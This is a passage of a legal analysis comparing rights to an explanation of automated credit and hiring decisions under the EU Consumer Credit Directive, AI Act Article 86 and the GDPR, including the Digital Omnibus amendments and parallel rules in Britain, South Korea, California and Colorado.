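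The explanation must be clear and comprehensible, and must cover the assessment, the logic and risks of the automated processing, and the effect of that processing on the decision. Recital 56 adds the main variables to this list. The directive does not define "risks", a word that is not in the GDPR's corresponding wording. A lender might reasonably take it to mean the chance that its model is wrong about someone.

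Because the directive uses the word "involves", a borrower does not have to prove that an employee merely rubber-stamped the result or that the bank relied strongly on a score, as many GDPR cases required. Recital 56 justifies this on the ground that credit scoring determines who gets money and essential services such as housing and electricity. The directive sets no minimum amount of automation. Read literally, it covers even a spreadsheet that adds up a customer's income and expenses, although a lender could easily explain that calculation.

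The right belongs to consumers, so people borrowing for a business cannot use it. The directive also excludes home mortgages and most loans above €100,000. But it covers loans under €200 and many buy-now-pay-later offers, according to a summary by the European Parliament. In 2025 judges in Munich thought that having to pay an online shop in advance because of a bad score does not significantly affect a customer. Under the directive, a customer applying for credit it covers would not have to show a significant effect to get an explanation.

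The wording covers any automated assessment of creditworthiness, so she can ask for an explanation even if she was not refused. Someone who asked for €10,000 and was offered €6,000 can ask why. For the price of the loan, Article 13 requires lenders to tell consumers that they based a personalised offer on automated processing, but not to explain that processing. A borrower offered 12% interest when her neighbour pays 8% may therefore learn only that the lender used automated processing.

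### What the lender must volunteer

Article 18(9) requires the lender to inform a rejected applicant without delay. If it used an automated assessment, the lender must also tell her so and inform her of her right to a human assessment and the procedure for contesting the decision. If the lender refused her on the basis of a credit database, Article 19(6) requires it to tell her, free of charge, which database it consulted, the result and the categories of data it took into account.

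This is close to what American lenders have had to do since the 1970s. It is better in one respect, because the "result" of consulting the database should include the two missed payments on the loan applicant's file, so she could find the false one without making a request. She might find it earlier, because Article 19(7) requires that consumers be informed within 30 days when a database registers arrears against them. A lender could still write only "negative entry", which would be a poor way to report a result, but it might be able to keep doing so until somebody complained.

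The lender must also document its assessment procedure and keep the information it used, so a regulator can compare an explanation with those records. The lender must explain the score even when an agency calculated it. A bank that cannot explain a score it bought will have to require the agency, by contract, to disclose the logic, as the critics of the SCHUFA judgment wanted.

Article 18(8) sets no deadline for the explanation, and a review does not have to end in a loan. If the applicant proves that the record of one missed payment was false, the lender has to review its decision, but Recital 56 makes clear that it may still refuse.

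Countries have put the directive into national law at different speeds. France adopted an ordinance on 2 September 2025, more than two months before the deadline. In a presentation on Germany's draft bill, Muller noted that the bill included every duty on creditworthiness assessments but did not spell out what the obligation to explain credit decisions requires. If other countries copy the directive's wording in the same way, judges will have to supply the detail. They can take much of it from the Court of Justice's 2025 ruling on the GDPR, because the directive, like the GDPR, refers to the "logic" and "significance" of the processing. Where a country has not yet put the directive into law, a consumer generally cannot enforce it against a private bank.

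### Article 86 of the AI Act

In *Automated processing of data in the granting of credits*, Arroyo Amayuelas (2025) argues that the directive's rule needs both the GDPR and the AI Act to complement it. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, includes its own right to an explanation in Article 86.

That article applies when a deployer (the organisation using an AI system) bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

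Annex III of the Act lists the systems, which include software for hiring, promotion and dismissal, for university admissions and grading, for credit scoring, for pricing life and health insurance, and for deciding on public benefits. The list also includes some police, migration and court systems. Article 86 does not cover systems that run critical infrastructure such as electricity networks, and the credit category excludes fraud detection. A listed system can also be exempt from the high-risk label if it only performs a narrow or preparatory task, unless it profiles people.

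Article 86 of the AI Act does not contain the word "solely". In the example of the employer whose software ranked 400 job applicants and whose recruiter read the top 40 applications, those 40 probably have no right to the logic under the GDPR, because a person made a real decision about them. Under Article 86, all 400 could ask for an explanation. The woman whom the software ranked 55th because it misread her dates could learn that a ranking had kept her application from the recruiter. It is less certain that the "main elements" would include the two-year gap on her record, but an explanation that left out the main cause of her low rank would hardly be meaningful.

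Article 86 has limits that the GDPR does not. It gives people no right to a review, and it is not on the Act's list of provisions whose breach carries fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, so any penalty depends on national rules. EU or national law can make exceptions to it under Article 86(2), and under Article 86(3) the right exists only to the extent that EU law does not already provide it elsewhere. The GDPR therefore takes precedence for solely automated decisions, the credit directive for most consumer loans, and the Platform Work Directive for couriers.

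Article 86 is still useful, most of all in hiring, education, insurance and mortgages, when a person formally makes the decision but software influences it.

### Does Article 86 apply yet?

Under the original Act, Article 86 and the rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk rules. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026) reports that the EU institutions negotiated a compromise on 6 May 2026 and that the member states' representatives confirmed it a week later. The new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring and credit, is 2 December 2027. CADE's *EU Council agrees position to simplify implementation of AI rules* shows that governments had already settled on that date in their negotiating position.

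The amendment delayed only some of the rules. The transparency duties in Article 50, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, kept their August 2026 date (EACCNY, 2026). The postponed rules are in Chapter III, which defines high-risk systems and sets out what their makers and users must do. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, on enforcement, so, going by the text, it has probably applied since 2 August 2026.

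A lender that received a request for an explanation today could reasonably answer that no system is legally high-risk until the rule that classifies them takes effect in December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

The other answer is harder to rebut. Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems that organisations put into service before the high-risk rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, it exempts them from the whole Act, including Article 86. A lender could keep using its present model after December 2027 and owe no explanation under Article 86 until it significantly redesigned the model. Unlike public authorities, private companies have no final deadline for bringing old systems into line.

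The delay also postpones two rules that would make the right work. One requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system is used to make or assist decisions about them. The other requires makers to give deployers the information they need to interpret the system's output. An applicant can cite Article 86 in a letter now, but she would be unwise to rely on it alone.

### One refusal under three laws

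| | GDPR | Consumer Credit Directive | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing | A decision based on a listed high-risk system, with significant effects that the person considers harmful |
| Who must explain | The controller, which can be a credit agency | The lender | The deployer |
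| Content | The procedure and principles actually applied, and the consequences | The assessment, the logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Exceptions | Trade secrets and other people's data, weighed case by case; unfounded or excessive requests | Business loans, home mortgages, most loans above €100,000 | Critical infrastructure; limits in other laws; rights that EU law already provides |
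| Start date | 25 May 2018 | 20 November 2026, through national law | 2 August 2026 on its wording, but high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 |

Suppose the loan applicant's score of 470 goes to a loan officer, who has the authority to approve her anyway. The officer spends 20 minutes on the file, sees two missed payments and refuses her.

Under the GDPR, this counts as meaningful human involvement. The applicant can get a copy of her data, including the score and the two missed payments, but on the Amsterdam court's reading she has no right to be told the logic. She would have to notice the false entry herself and guess how much it mattered.

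The 20 minutes the officer spent do not affect her right under the credit directive. The lender should name the database in its refusal letter and say what it found there. She can ask how the score was produced and how it affected the officer's decision, and then request a review. If she missed the other payment while in hospital, she can say so, and someone at the lender has to consider it.

Article 86 would probably not cover this lender, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, such as the three-part formula. If the lender used a machine-learning model instead, the system would be on the list, but the credit directive would already give her most of what Article 86 offers. Article 86 might add only the officer's own reasons, since it covers the main elements of the decision, while the directive requires an explanation of the creditworthiness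 assessment. If the officer had refused her because the bank was cutting back on small loans, only Article 86 would clearly oblige the bank to tell her.

### The plan to rewrite Article 22

While these rights were taking effect, the Commission proposed to loosen the GDPR. Its proposal of 19 November 2025, part of the Digital Omnibus package, would amend several digital laws to reduce costs for businesses. According to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Commission said it did not intend to weaken protections.

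Article 22 now gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with exceptions for contracts, consent and legal authorisation. The Commission's proposal would instead say that organisations may take such decisions, but only in those three cases. The two versions are logically equivalent, since a lender must fit one of the three cases under both, but the wording could matter in practice because courts tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly and might read a list of permitted cases more generously.

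The larger change is to the contract exception, which allows an automated decision that is "necessary" for entering into or performing a contract. The Commission would add that a decision can meet this test regardless of whether a human could have made it. Austria's data protection authority accepted that an energy supplier with 6,000 applications a month had to automate. A small lender with 60 a month could check them by hand in 30 hours, at the same half an hour each, so under current law a regulator could tell it to have an employee do the work. Under the proposal, the lender could answer that it doesn't matter whether an employee could do it.

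It is then hard to see what "necessary" would still rule out. Under the Commission's recital, a controller should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated systems, but this does not involve comparing those systems with a human decision-maker.

The proposal has some advantages. Lenders would have clearer rules, and customers could get answers in seconds while keeping the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. The proposal might also lead to more explanations. A company now has a reason to have an employee sign off on the software's decisions, because this can exempt it from explaining the logic. If it were allowed to automate fully, it might remove the employee and would then have to give the explanation.

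But the applicant would lose a review she now gets without asking and instead get one she has to request, and few people make such requests. *The Digital Omnibus*, by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, calls Article 22 a key safeguard against harmful automated decisions and the proposal an attempt to weaken it.

### Who may ask for their data?

The Commission's other proposed change would let a controller refuse an access request, or charge a fee, when someone abuses the right of access "for purposes other than the protection of their data". Controllers can already refuse requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive.

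In the recital, the Commission gives examples of abuse, such as a person who tries to provoke a refusal to demand compensation, or who offers to withdraw a request in return for some benefit. These are fair examples, but the wording covers much more. A lender could call a request abusive because the applicant wants her file to sue or to improve her next application, although the Court of Justice's 2023 ruling on medical records allows requests for both purposes.

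The Commission also wanted to lower the burden of proof for controllers who call a request excessive, and to have "overly broad and undifferentiated" requests count as excessive. This would disadvantage people who do not know what data a company holds about them. The loan applicant, for example, cannot ask specifically about a missed payment she has never heard of.

Workers have as much to lose from the proposal as borrowers do. The Uber drivers in Amsterdam used access requests to fight the closure of their accounts, a purpose that a company could easily describe as an employment dispute rather than data protection. In November, Turki (2026) reported in netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* series on a European Trade Union Institute study that concluded that the proposal weakens employees' data protection rights.

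### What the Council kept

The Council's first draft dropped the change to the structure of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Article 22 was under discussion again by 21 May, when the Presidency, the country that chairs the Council's meetings, circulated the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). That text undid some of the Commission's changes and kept others.

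| Subject | Commission, November 2025 | Council draft, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of Article 22 | Organisations may automate decisions if an exception applies | People have a right not to be subject to such decisions, with exceptions |
| Contract exception | Applies even if a human could decide | A recital still says that this possibility does not prevent automation |
| Abuse of access requests | Using the right for purposes other than data protection | An abusive intention that the controller can demonstrate |
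| Broad requests | Count as excessive | Remark removed |
| Repeated requests | No separate reassurance | Not automatically excessive, but may indicate abuse |

Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* also highlighted the restored right in the recital. The old form has returned, but the sentence that weakens the necessity test survives, at least in the preamble, so the critics have won less than it seems. A court could use the recital to interpret the vague word "necessary", as the Court of Justice used one to interpret "meaningful information" in 2025.

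The improvement on access requests is real. A company could no longer refuse a request because of the applicant's purpose alone, and would have to show that she meant to abuse the right. But the draft also added a new example of abuse, which is using a right with the intention "to adversely affect a judicial procedure". Collecting evidence for an honest lawsuit should not count as abuse, but the company facing the lawsuit may disagree, and its own lawyers would write the refusal.

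The draft also limits a planned exemption from the Article 13 notices. The exemption would spare craftsmen and sports clubs from telling people what they already know, but it would not apply to anyone who takes solely automated decisions. A lender that takes such decisions would still have to tell people about them.

Governments were due to settle their position at the end of June, but Germany and seven other countries asked for more time (*Digital Omnibus*, 2026, by AAVIT, a Czech technology association). The governments reached agreement on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026).

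Reports of the October agreement mostly concern other parts of the package. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White, 2026) lists the definition of personal data, AI training, cookies and the reporting of security incidents, but does not mention Article 22 or access requests. This is some evidence that the governments made no major changes on either subject after May, though the exact wording could still have changed.

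In *AI* (2026), the privacy group noyb argues that a different article of the Council's text would make almost any use of personal data lawful if it happens "in the context" of AI. Even if noyb is right, a lender that relied on that article to train a scoring model would still need an exception under Article 22 before letting the model refuse people, and would still have to give them an explanation.

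Business groups have the opposite complaint. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv accused the Council of retreating from simplifying the GDPR.

### Waiting for Parliament

The amendments cannot become law until the European Parliament has adopted its position and negotiated a common text with the Council. Rudl reported that Parliament expected to be ready in February 2027. In March 2026, EU leaders had asked for agreement on all such packages by the end of the year, which is no longer possible for this one.

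Parliament is divided. According to Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus*, its negotiations paused at one stage because the European People's Party, the largest group, was split. noyb's *Ranking* (2026) counts more than 1,000 amendments proposed by members to the parts on the GDPR and online privacy. On 19 November 2026, a year after the proposal, a large coalition of organisations urged legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights for simplification (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

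For now, Articles 12, 15 and 22 of the GDPR are the same as they were in 2018. None of the proposed changes would alter the words "meaningful information about the logic involved". A person who asks a lender for an explanation today has the same right as before, and the lender cannot cite the proposed changes as a reason to refuse.

### Britain, South Korea and two American states

Britain has already made a change like the one the Commission wants, and gone further. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the British version of the GDPR in February 2026. A company may now make solely automated decisions without relying on a contract, consent or a specific law, unless it uses sensitive data such as health records. A British lender can therefore rely on its legitimate interests to automate its refusals.

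In return, the company must give people information about the significant decisions it has taken about them, let them respond, provide human intervention on request and allow them to contest the result. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, so a company is less able to avoid these duties by adding a token reviewer. A British applicant therefore has less protection from automated decisions than a German one, but she is still entitled to information about them. The list of safeguards does not contain the word "explanation", so how much she learns will depend on how regulators and courts interpret "information".

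Since March 2024, Article 37-2 of South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act has let people ask for an explanation of a decision made by a fully automated system, including one that uses AI. They can also refuse such a decision if it significantly affects their rights or duties, unless it rests on consent, a contract or a law. The right to an explanation doesn't require a significant effect, so a Korean customer could ask about a decision that a European court might consider too trivial. But the Korean right shares the GDPR's main weakness, which is that it doesn't cover decisions in which an employee is genuinely involved.

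California's privacy regulator has written rules that will apply to automated decisions from 1 January 2027. They cover decisions about jobs, housing, education, health care and lending, if software replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. A business must give notice before it uses the software and, in many cases, let people opt out. If someone asks afterwards, the business must tell her enough about the logic to understand how the software used her data to produce its output about her, and how the business used that output.

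The rules count an employee as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, examines it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. The Amsterdam court of appeal applied nearly the same test to Uber's reviewers, but here the rules set it out in advance. They will help job applicants more than borrowers because California's privacy law exempts much of the data that federal financial privacy law already covers.

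Colorado's amended AI law, which starts on the same day, includes a right to see and correct the data that applies to banks, where California's is weak. Californians may get a better account of the software's logic when they are turned down for a job, but a Coloradan who is refused a loan is more likely to find an error in the data, such as a payment wrongly recorded as missed.
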